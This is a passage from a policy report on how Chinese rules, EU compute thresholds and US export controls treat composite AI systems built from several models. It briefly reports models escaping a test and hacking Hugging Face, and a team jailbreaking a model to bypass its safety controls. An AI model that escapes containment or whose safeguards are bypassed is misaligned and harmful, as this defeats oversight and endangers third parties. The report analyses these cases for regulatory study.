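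The makers of System A's models may also have duties. Rules on synthetic content in force since January 2023 require both service providers and "technical supporters" to file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion, according to Han Kun's April 2026 overview of Chinese AI rules.

### Must every model behind a router be filed?

China's rules apparently did close the gap in 2024. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, required any service based on a third party's foundation model to use one that had been filed. It defined a foundation model as a deep neural network trained on large amounts of data for general goals and adaptable to many tasks. All four of System A's models fit that definition, but System D's narrow scientific tools would not.

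The national standard that followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has no such clause. It took effect on 1 November 2025. In *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, Geopolitechs (2024) noted the omission in a draft and attributed it to objections from industry and experts. It interpreted the change as freeing providers to fine-tune and offer open models such as Llama 3. The standard is only recommended, but its introduction describes it as supporting filing and registration, so a provider that ignores it may struggle to get approval.

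The Interim Measures require foundation models to come from "lawful sources", but they don't require those models to have been filed. If all four of System A's models have been filed, the integrator can probably use the lighter registration. If one hasn't, the integrator would presumably need a full filing with its own security assessment. The Guangzhou guide doesn't cover services that mix filed and unfiled models.

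The standard's safety test is also hard to apply to a router. Assessors sample at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Suppose System A's router sends 90% of the questions to three models that each give acceptable answers 95% of the time, and the other 10% to a fourth model that does so 80% of the time. The combined rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%

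The service passes, although the fourth model would fail by itself. The test applies to a model's output before any filtering, and the standard doesn't specify whether each model in a service must pass separately.

Other parts of the standard assume that the provider trains its own model. The provider is supposed to track safety during training and regularly check the model for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). An integrator that rents its models could do little of this. The transparency rules suit composite systems better, since the provider has to give users summary information about "the models, algorithms, and other components" in the service.

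### Labels and artificial companions

Later rules also place duties on services. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory standard since 1 September 2025, covers visible labels and hidden ones for software. The Interim Measures make the provider responsible for labelling images and video, so System A's integrator would have to label them whichever model made them.

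China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft covered services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with the public in China, according to Global Times' *China’s cyberspace authority releases draft measures to regulate anthropomorphic AI interaction services*. Shortly before the final rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable the customised agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps, according to Wency Chen's *Are we human?* (2026). The rules concern a way of using models, and the companies responded by removing that feature.

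Lin Wei, president of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, explained the reasons for this approach in an article that the Cyberspace Administration of China published with the draft. He argued that AI is moving from practical help towards emotional engagement, which blurs the line between people and machines and may damage citizens' rights and social trust. He also wanted clear responsibilities at each stage of developing and deploying a service. The harms he describes arise between a product and its users, so it makes sense to regulate the product. His argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where the victim may never have used the service.

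### AlienChat

A Shanghai court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot built on another company's model, which suggests that Chinese courts will look at the assembled product too. The developers released the app in 2023, and police detained them in April 2024. HaystackID's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* reports that by then the app had 116,000 registered users and about 24,000 paying subscribers, who had paid more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000). The court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

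Both appealed. The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court began hearing the case on 14 January 2026, then adjourned to wait for expert opinions on the technology, as The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reported. A few days later the court was still considering whether to appoint experts, according to MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026). The outcome remains unclear.

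If experts showed that the underlying model readily produced the explicit content without the developers' prompts, this would weaken the first court's finding, reported by Sun and colleagues, that system-level components had elicited that content.

In a separate case, a court in Zhejiang sentenced six people after a former game programmer and his team modified a generative model to bypass its safety controls and sold obscene images and videos. The source is an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026). In both cases, the people who adapted the AI and sold the result were punished.

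Neither case shows how a court would treat dangerous capability, because both concerned illegal content that the systems had already produced. If System A could carry out a serious cyberattack but nobody had used it for one, prosecutors could not bring this kind of case.

### How would systems A and D fare?

| System and use | Do the Interim Measures apply? | Likely procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A, public chat assistant, all four models filed | Yes | Algorithm filing and registration |
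| A, public chat assistant, one model unfiled | Yes | Algorithm filing and probably a full service filing |
| A, sold to shops for their customer-service chats | Probably | Depends on its influence on public opinion |
| A, used only by a company's own staff | No | None under the Measures |
| D, used inside a research institute | No | None under the Measures |
| D, offered to the public as an enzyme-design assistant | Yes | Possibly none, if it can't influence public opinion |

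The main strength of the Chinese approach, shown in the first two rows, is that it covers both a router and a single large model if they offer the same public service. An integrator therefore can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among smaller models, and regulators don't need to decide whether four models are legally one.

Registration brings back some of the original problem, though. If four developers have each filed a model, each has submitted a security assessment for its own service, but the integrator that combines them doesn't have to submit one for the combination. Officials can still try the combined service through the test accounts.

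The exclusion for internal use is probably a larger gap. A security company could run System A on its own servers to search for software flaws, and a laboratory could use System D to design proteins, without offering anything to the public. A composite system's abilities could matter most in these kinds of work. Other Chinese laws may apply, including the cybersecurity and data laws on which the Measures rest, but the generative AI procedures would not.

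System D also shows that the public-opinion test has little to do with physical danger. An enzyme-design assistant is unlikely to mobilise crowds, so it might need no filing even if the public could use it. A chatbot that discusses the news would probably need one, although it may be much less capable in biology.

### What do the safety tests look for?

The 31 risks in the 2025 standard fall into five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive services such as medical information. The first group includes promoting terrorism and violence, and anything else the law prohibits. An assessor might use that last item to fail a model that writes working attack software, but the standard doesn't require a test for this.

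The method also wouldn't reveal what four models can achieve together over hundreds of steps with tools, because assessors put questions to the model and judge its answers. The EU's Code of Practice calls for tests of such capabilities, but only from makers of systemic-risk models.

TC260's 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no equivalent passage.

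### New rules for agents

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and two other national agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). This definition is based on what the assembled system does, so it could include a composite system regardless of which models it contains. The agencies presented the guidelines as a way to foster the orderly growth of agents as products, and listed 19 uses to encourage.

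City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a tiered approach. Agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while developers in low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The headline uses the word "regulations", but Xinhua calls the measures "guidelines", and authorities would presumably need further rules to enforce most of them.

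In June 2026 China adopted its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives each agent a digital identity (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). These identities could help investigators trace which agent did what when several work together. TC260 then consulted on security requirements for interactions between agents from 29 July to 12 August (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*). That work deals more directly with combinations than the 2023 Measures do, although it treats them as a cybersecurity problem.

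Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In July, Baidu and other firms signed a pact on how agents handle personal information (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026). On 4 November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a broader pact, led by a research institute under the industry ministry. Its eight measures include verifying agents, making them work together across platforms and protecting them from attack (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). None is a commitment to test agents for dangerous capabilities before release.

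The State Council's 2026 work plan called for faster progress on AI law, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, so binding legislation may follow. If that legislation adopts the tiers in the May guidelines, its treatment of composite systems will depend on the sector. A version of System D that helps doctors choose treatments could face filing requirements and recalls even if its models are small. System A, sold as an office assistant, would probably be left to self-regulation even if it could also attack computer networks.

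## Do the thresholds lead developers to build composite systems?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public evidence that any developer built a composite system to stay below a compute threshold. Companies combine models for other reasons, mostly to save money and avoid depending on one supplier. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because few researchers seem to have looked and the European Commission could not fine model makers before August 2026.

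A developer deliberately avoids a threshold if it would otherwise have trained one large model but splits the work among smaller ones to stay below the limit. Another developer may choose small models because they are cheap and escape the same duties without thinking about them. The resulting systems could be equally dangerous, but a rule against deliberate avoidance would not apply to the second developer.

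### Is anyone doing it on purpose?

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, study "avoision", meaning conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It has happened in other industries. By their account, Chrysler set the distance between the wheels of a 2001 car so that it would count as a light truck, a category with less burdensome environmental requirements. They suggest that developers might avoid the 10^25 FLOP threshold by using small models that perform like large ones, distilling a small model from a large one, or spreading training over so many devices that the compute becomes hard to measure. They do not list joining several small models. They found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act, which was still new, and offer these strategies as hypotheses.

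Internal documents, such as a memo comparing two designs by their regulatory status, would be the most direct evidence. None seems to have become public. Investigations and lawsuits often uncover such documents, but enforcement of the EU's model rules began only months ago.

The closest public statement is in Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, which advertises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Fugu is a language model that answers a request itself or delegates it to other models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If one supplier withdraws its model, Fugu sends the work to the others. This design aims to protect customers from losing access to a model, not to avoid the duties of model makers. Most of the models in the pool are also frontier models. The design did not take Fugu outside European law either. According to noze's *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI did not offer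 it in the EU at launch while it worked on compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

A cluster of training runs just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would also suggest that developers are avoiding the thresholds, but no published study seems to have tested for one.

The remaining sign would be developers changing their architecture after a rule was adopted. The closest research is on release dates. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported that 11% were delayed in the EU or never released there, compared with 7% for the UK. GDPR accounted for most of the regulatory delays, and the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. These companies therefore respond to regulation, but the study did not examine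 whether they also changed their designs, and its data ended before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### Why companies combine models anyway

Developers most often build composite systems to save money. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheap model to select the relevant context and a larger one for the main work. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, uses small tuned models for repetitive jobs, such as matching people to projects, and reserves larger ones for open-ended work.

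Speed matters too. In *Why enterprises can’t afford to standardize on one AI model*, Ross (2026), who works for the developer software company GitLab, writes that code completion needs an answer in under a second, which may favour a small model on local hardware. He adds that a frontier model may not meet a company's rules on where its data can be stored. Business Standard also mentions companies that keep certain data on their own infrastructure. Law can therefore push a company towards a composite system through rules on data rather than through the thresholds. Fugu, for instance, lets customers remove models from the pool for privacy or compliance.

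Using several suppliers also gives a company a fallback if one has an outage, raises its prices or retires a model. An executive at Veritone, which sells software for managing many models, makes this case in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI requires flexible orchestration over risky model lock-in*. Neither he nor Business Standard lists compute thresholds among the reasons. A vendor might not advertise its product as a way to avoid legal requirements, although Sakana AI did advertise freedom from export controls.

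Surveys suggest that using several models is now normal, though most come from companies with something to sell:

- F5, which sells tools for managing network traffic, found that organisations operate or evaluate seven models on average, according to Help Net Security's *Multi-model AI is creating a routing headache for enterprises* (2026).
- F5 also claims that 52% of organisations chain or orchestrate several models, a figure in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026).
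- The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies and found that 81% used three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. It is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes.

Only the 52% figure is about combining models in one workflow. A company that uses one model for customer service and another for programming does not necessarily have a composite system. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 78% of the companies had OpenAI models in production and many were moving further towards closed models. These companies were probably not trying to avoid regulated models, since they were buying from the developers most likely to have them.

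### What would avoidance cost?

Suppose a developer can train either one model with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP or the four models of System A with the same total. Assume that training costs the same and that the two products perform equally well, which is generous to the combination given the evidence on small models. The threshold then changes the developer's choice only if

0 < E + I < K

Here E is the yearly engineering cost of maintaining the combination, K is the yearly cost of the duties it avoids, and I is its extra inference cost, which is negative if the combination is cheaper to run. If E + I is below zero, the developer would choose the combination even if there were no rule. If E + I is above K, complying is cheaper.

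Published estimates of K vary widely. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) puts compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission estimates that training a model at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. With a total investment of €50 million, compliance would cost €35,000 to €670,000. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time, and its figures predate the final Act. Yew and colleagues cite a much higher estimate of up to 17% on top of development costs, which would be up to €8.5 million here. That probably overstates the cost for such an expensive model, since documentation and testing costs don't grow in proportion to training costs.

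The engineering work needed to maintain a composite system is easy to underestimate. In Marshall's October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced a model in a production system within a year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and 13% found it almost effortless. In 45% of cases, the company either reworked the application after performance fell or went back to the old model. An integrator has four times as many replacements to manage in a system with four models as in a system with one.

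In the table, E is €0.6 million, assuming four engineers at €150,000 each. The table also uses an assumed running cost of €10 million a year for the single large model and includes the whole compliance estimate in one year's costs. These inputs are illustrative, as are the changes in running costs and the delay.

| Assumptions | Duties avoided (K) | Extra cost of the combination (E + I) | Cheaper choice |
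|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society's upper estimate; combination costs 20% more to run | €0.67 million | €2.6 million | Comply, by €1.93 million |
| 17% overhead; combination costs 20% more to run | €8.5 million | €2.6 million | Combine, by €5.9 million |
| Upper estimate plus a delay that loses €5 million; combination costs 20% more to run | €5.67 million | €2.6 million | Combine, by €3.07 million |
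| Upper estimate; combination costs 30% less to run | €0.67 million | −€2.4 million | Combine, even without the rule |

The delay in the third row is one month for a product that earns €60 million a year. The time lost to compliance might therefore matter more than the paperwork, although GovAI's study gives no sign that the AI Act had delayed releases by May 2026. K is somewhat too high in every row, because the makers of the four smaller models would still have the basic documentation and copyright duties.

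Even a developer determined to avoid the duties has simpler options than a composite system. It could train one model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and let it use more computation at run time, with no router to maintain. Pistillo and Villalobos describe another option, which is to train a large model, never release it, and sell only a smaller one distilled from it. They add that the success of this approach depends on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether they check unreleased models.

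### Who has a reason to avoid the threshold?

A large laboratory gains little by replacing one regulated model with several small ones, because it usually has other models above the threshold and would still need its safety framework, evaluators and incident-reporting procedures. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August 2026, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had previously opposed the law. One request doesn't show how a company designs its products, but a company spending heavily to escape a law would be unlikely to ask for a stronger version of it.

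The incentive is strongest for a company about to train its first model above a threshold. Few companies in the United States are in this position. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 FLOP, and a California Legislature analysis quoted supporters of SB 53 as saying that the companies involved spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The EU's lower threshold affects more companies, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. If the Commission does not change the threshold, many more developers will face the choice in the table.

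Most small integrators never had systemic-risk duties to avoid. When an integrator rents a frontier model, those duties stay with the model's maker, and the integrator pays for compliance only through the price. If the maker spends €5 million a year on compliance and recovers it from €1 billion of revenue, prices rise by 0.5%. The companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey expected to spend an average of $11.6 million each on language models in 2026, so the increase would cost the average company about $58,000. Cutting the same bill by 10% through routing would save $1.16 million, twenty times as much.

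Integrators "typically seek to avoid" becoming the legal provider of a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. This could lead them to use prompts and scaffolds instead of fine-tuning. But the pressure should be slight, because Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that the AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties. Marshall found that PayPal has cut back on fine-tuning because it takes a specialist team, which has to repeat the work for each new model. An observer who saw only the change in design could easily mistake it for an attempt to avoid legal duties.

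### What if the law covered every combination?

A rule that covered every combination of models would close the gap, but it would apply mostly to harmless products. The car insurance app described at the start, which combines a language model with a damage estimator, doesn't need to be tested for whether it can help with biological weapons. Suppose the rule applied to 10,000 integrators, each assessment cost €50,000 a year, and ten of the systems had seriously dangerous capabilities. The assessments would cost €500 million a year in total, or €50 million for each dangerous system. These figures are invented too, but the cost per dangerous system will be high whenever such systems are rare and the rule doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

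A rule triggered by the number of models could also make products worse. In the simulated bank described earlier, adding a second copy of the model to review each action reduced violations by a third. The rule could discourage integrators from adding such a reviewer. It could also push them towards a single large model whose maker would handle compliance.

Exempting small companies would reduce the burden, but a small company can assemble System A as easily as a large one. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage sees a basic tension in the AI Act between matching duties to risk and treating small businesses and open-source developers as nearly untouchable. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) include the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces as it implements SB 53.

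### How could researchers detect an effect?

A test for clustering would compare the number of training runs just below and just above a threshold. Suppose researchers found 40 models between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with 30 below 10^25 and 10 above. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, 30 or more would fall below the threshold about once in 900 trials. But smaller models are more common, so the researchers would also need to check whether the same imbalance appeared before the EU agreed its threshold in December 2023, or around compute levels with no legal meaning. The data would be hard to get, because developers must notify the Commission about models above 10^25 FLOP but not about those just below, and outside estimates may be too rough to separate 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25.

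A cluster of models just below a threshold would show that developers were limiting the size of their models, but not that they were combining them to compensate. A better sign would be a company that sold one large model in a country without a threshold and a router over smaller models in the EU, particularly if the EU version cost more to run or performed worse. Price, speed and privacy could not easily explain that choice, though local data rules might. If the Commission raised its threshold and developers soon replaced their combinations with single models just under the new one, the old threshold had probably influenced what they built.

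## What does export control show about regulating parts and wholes?

US export rules have dealt for decades with powerful products assembled from ordinary parts. They include several tests for when a part brings the whole product under control, but most require at least one controlled part, and System A has none. Its closest precedent is the computer cluster of the 1990s. Buyers linked ordinary machines until the combination outperformed computers that needed an export licence, and officials responded mostly by raising the performance level above which a licence was required.

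The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover many goods, software and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), known as ITAR, cover items on the US Munitions List.

### How much of the product is controlled?

The de minimis rule applies when a company outside the United States puts controlled American parts into its own product and ships the product to another country. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in its text of August 2026, compares two values:

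share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished product

A foreign-made product generally stays outside the American rules if controlled American parts make up 25% or less of its value. For a few destinations under the strictest controls, such as Cuba and Iran, the limit is 10%. If a machine worth $1,000,000 contains $200,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 20%, so the rule would exempt a shipment to most countries but not one to Iran.

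The share can differ by destination. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* count American parts only if they would need a licence or a licence exception to go where the finished product is going. If only $90,000 of the parts in the example met that condition for one country, the share there would be 9%. The share also falls if the maker adds uncontrolled equipment. With another $1,000,000 of it, the same $200,000 of parts would make up 10% of the product and meet both limits, although the parts would work as well as before.

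For some items, BIS allows no controlled content. These include certain military items bound for countries under a US arms embargo, and powerful foreign-made computers that contain controlled American chips and are bound for certain countries.

A value share would be a poor measure of a composite AI system. Suppose the integrator of System C, the scaffold around another company's frontier model, spends $60 of every $100 of revenue on access to the model. If the model's maker cuts its price by two thirds, the share falls from 60% to 20%, and the product drops below the 25% line without losing any capability. A model with free weights would have a share of zero.

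BIS already treats software differently from machine parts. American software that a company ships separately from a foreign product gets no de minimis allowance. Software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, for example from a public website, is mostly outside the regulations, and many open-weight models would presumably qualify. But BIS still regulates files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Lawmakers could similarly regulate particular dangerous models that are posted online, though enforcing this against copies already in circulation would be hard.

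### Parts inside a product and parts made for it

ITAR is stricter, under what exporters call the see-through rule. In October 2020 guidance, reported in Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020), the State Department explained that controls do not "disappear simply because the defense article is integrated into another item". The value of the part doesn't matter. Learn Export Compliance's *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule* gives the example of a single ITAR-controlled part bringing an entire commercial aircraft under ITAR. The rule is meant to stop someone from buying the finished product and taking out the part.

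This approach suits System C better than a value share does, because the frontier model stays regulated inside any scaffold. But the reason for the rule applies fully only if the integrator hands over the weights, because a customer who reaches the model through an interface can use it but can't remove it from the product. For System A, a regulator would examine the models behind the router and find four models below the threshold.

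A see-through rule could be more useful for System D, a general model with narrow scientific tools. If a government listed a particular biological model as dangerous, the rule would keep that model controlled inside any larger system, however small the general model directing it. But the regulator would have to know which tools to list, and the rule would miss dangers that arise only when several unlisted tools are combined.

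Regulators also need a way to cover parts that nobody has listed by name. For this, many control lists use the term "specially designed". Under ITAR, an exporter classifies a part in roughly these steps:

1. The exporter looks for an entry that names the part. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) gives such an entry priority over a general one for specially designed parts.
2. If only a general entry fits, the exporter asks whether the part is for use in or with a military item, or has properties that are peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance.
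3. The exporter then checks the exclusions, which release ordinary screws and bolts, for example, and parts equivalent to those in uncontrolled products already in production.

An AI version of this test could cover a scaffold that a company wrote to get more out of one frontier model. It would probably exempt a general scaffold that works with any chat model, since ITAR excludes parts developed for both military and uncontrolled products. An integrator could therefore claim the exclusion by making its scaffold also work with an unregulated model. The test wouldn't cover System A's router, because System A has no regulated model for the router to serve.

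### Following technology into what it makes

A product can fall under American rules without containing anything American. Suppose a company in Taiwan makes an advanced AI chip from a local design and local materials, so the chip's de minimis share is zero. Under the foreign direct product rules, BIS also looks at how the company made the chip. The regulations cover the chip if it is of a listed type and is the direct product of listed American technology or software. They also cover it if it comes from a plant with an essential machine, such as a testing machine, that is itself the direct product of such technology. Each version of the rule adds a condition about where the item is going or who will use it, and most require the company to have "knowledge" of the destination or user.

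The nearest equivalent in AI is distillation. A direct product rule for models would cover a distilled model, even one trained with little compute, because a regulated model helped to train it. New York's original RAISE Act included a limited version of this idea, but legislators later removed it. If all four of System A's models had been distilled from frontier models, such a rule could cover each of them.

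But tracing which models' output a model was trained on is much harder than tracing which machines a factory uses. Only a few companies make the most advanced chip-making equipment, and they know who bought it. A supplier can also certify in writing to its customers that an item may fall under the rules, although BIS does not consider this a sufficient check on its own. Text from frontier models, however, is all over the internet, usually unlabeled, so a developer may train on it without knowing.

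### How computer clusters overtook the limits

None of these techniques addresses a powerful whole made only from uncontrolled parts. Export officials faced that problem with high-performance computers, which the United States restricted because they help design nuclear weapons, break codes and develop conventional arms.

In the 1980s there were so few supercomputers that the United States and Japan could control them by name, using a list of about ten machines. In 1991 they switched to a performance limit measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from a machine's design. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the later limits.

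| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Who the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| 1996 | 7,000, or 2,000 for military users | Countries of concern, such as China, Russia and India |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same group |
| 2001 | 85,000 | The same group |
| 2002 | 190,000 | The same group |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Individual computers were improving quickly, and American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors because of the rules. Clusters were a separate problem, because a buyer could exceed the limit by combining machines that were each below it.

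Officials had a clear account of this early on. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a study paid for by the Commerce Department, argued that a limit makes sense only if three conditions hold:

- Some important military problems can't be solved properly without powerful computers.
- Countries of concern have the skill and resources to work on those problems.
- Governments can actually control the computers.

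The last condition set a floor for the limit, since controlling machines that anyone could obtain would achieve nothing. Goodman and colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The military uses set a ceiling, with one group starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. The range in which a limit could work was therefore narrow and likely to disappear as the floor rose.

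They judged a computer hard to control if it was small, cheap in its basic version, sold through dealers and in use in large numbers. It was also hard to control if owners could upgrade it themselves. A buyer could get a basic machine below the limit for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and add processors later without the manufacturer knowing. Open model weights have nearly all of these features in a more extreme form, and developers can add tools and run-time computation after downloading a model.

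Goodman and colleagues wrote that a cluster of computers is "only as controllable as its most controllable component". Most clusters had no controllable component, because builders used ordinary workstations, standard network cables and free software. Yet Goodman and colleagues advised against using clusters to set the limit, because a cluster was less useful than a single machine with the same theoretical speed. Its network could be 10 to 100 times worse at moving data than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters did very well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as analysing many images, but poorly on weather prediction, where the processors constantly need each other's results.

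Composite AI systems seem to have similar strengths. Small models working together did best where software could score each attempt separately, as in the Kaggle competitions described earlier. There is less evidence that they can handle long projects in which every step depends on the last.

### What did officials do about clusters?

By the end of the decade, the government had received several warnings. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), a follow-up study for the Commerce and Defense departments, found that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were clustering less powerful machines to get more computing power. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the committee recommended testing whether computers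 could be clustered before allowing their export. That May, the Commerce Department's technical advisers reported clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS.

The August 2000 limit required a licence for a single machine above 28,000 MTOPS, when the best clusters of readily available components were already two and a half times as fast. Four months later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, called the system ineffective because it covered only individual machines. It quoted a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis warning that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Cluster building was also widespread, and one facility in India, which the United States already suspected of links to weapons development, advertised its clustered design.

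GAO found no easy replacement for the limit. Commerce's advisers had examined three other measures of performance, and none solved the clustering problem. GAO recommended that a panel of experts study the alternatives. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already reviewing similar issues, but produced no documents about the reviews when GAO asked.

In January 2001 President Clinton raised the limit again. He said he would prefer to end the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but a 1998 law required him to keep them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) acknowledged that his report to Congress recognised clustering, but criticised it for not assessing what the newly decontrolled computers could do for foreign militaries. In December 2005 an international group of exporting countries agreed to replace MTOPS with a measure based on 64-bit calculations. By then the limits had little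 effect on ordinary computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so 20 machines of 10,000 each would together have exceeded the 2002 limit on paper.

There were good arguments for accepting this. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes data from real tests as well as a fast computer, and few countries have that data. But GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that officials had worked out the computing needs of foreign nuclear weapons programmes and no others, so they couldn't tell which uses a higher limit would allow.

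### How did the chip rules deal with splitting?

Regulators responded more successfully to redesign in the newer controls on AI chips. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of chips that had high processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links, and sold them legally in China.

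In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links and adopted total processing performance (TPP), which also takes account of how many bits each number has:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The A800 calculates equally fast, so it has the same TPP. BIS set the main limit at 4,800, so the A800's slower links no longer exempted it.

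A limit on TPP alone would still have allowed a manufacturer to divide one powerful chip into several weaker ones. BIS therefore added performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also exceeds the limit if its density is 5.92 or more. Suppose a manufacturer has a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres, and splits the design into equal pieces.

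| Design | TPP of each chip | Area of each chip (mm²) | Density | Over a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 5,000 | 800 | 6.25 | Yes, on TPP |
| Three chips | 1,667 | 267 | 6.25 | Yes, on density |
| Four chips | 1,250 | 200 | 6.25 | No, because TPP is below 1,600 |

Splitting a chip into several pieces does not change its density, so a limit on density makes it harder to avoid export controls by splitting. The manufacturer can still avoid them by making the pieces very small or using older, less dense technology, but the buyer then needs more chips, more electricity and more connections.

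Training compute per model, by contrast, falls when a developer splits a training run. If one large run is divided equally among four models, each uses a quarter of the compute. A measure of capability relative to training compute might not fall with splitting. But a model could score highly on it just by being small, efficient and harmless, whereas dense chips are useful mainly because buyers can combine many of them.

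BIS also has a rule for assembled supercomputers, which it defines as systems with a collective capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. Under the matching foreign direct product rule, ordinary foreign-made parts fall under American regulations if they were made with listed technology and the seller knows they will go into a supercomputer in China or Macau. This closes much of the gap that clusters opened in the 1990s, because a part can now be controlled on the basis of the system it will go into. The rule depends on sellers knowing their customers' plans, and on supercomputers being large and hard to hide.

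These rules were largely still in place in August 2026. BIS's text at that time applied the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to destinations worldwide. BIS also presumed that certain advanced chips exported by a chip factory or packaging company exceeded the limits and were for data centres unless the company showed otherwise. Chips that exceed a limit can sometimes still be sold. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, whose TPP is more than three times the limit, to approved customers in China.

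### The short-lived control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied export control to AI models themselves. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A direct product rule extended the controls to weights that companies trained abroad with controlled chips.

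The rule excluded published weights, so developers could exempt a model by releasing its weights openly. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, since keeping them from foreign buyers would have achieved little. Later training counted towards a model's total, but the rule made allowances for companies that only lightly fine-tuned an open model.

The control would have covered System C's model if its maker sent the weights abroad. An integrator that used the model through an interface would not have exported the weights, so its scaffold would not have needed a licence under this control. System A's models and System B's merged model were all far below the threshold, so the control would not have restricted their export.

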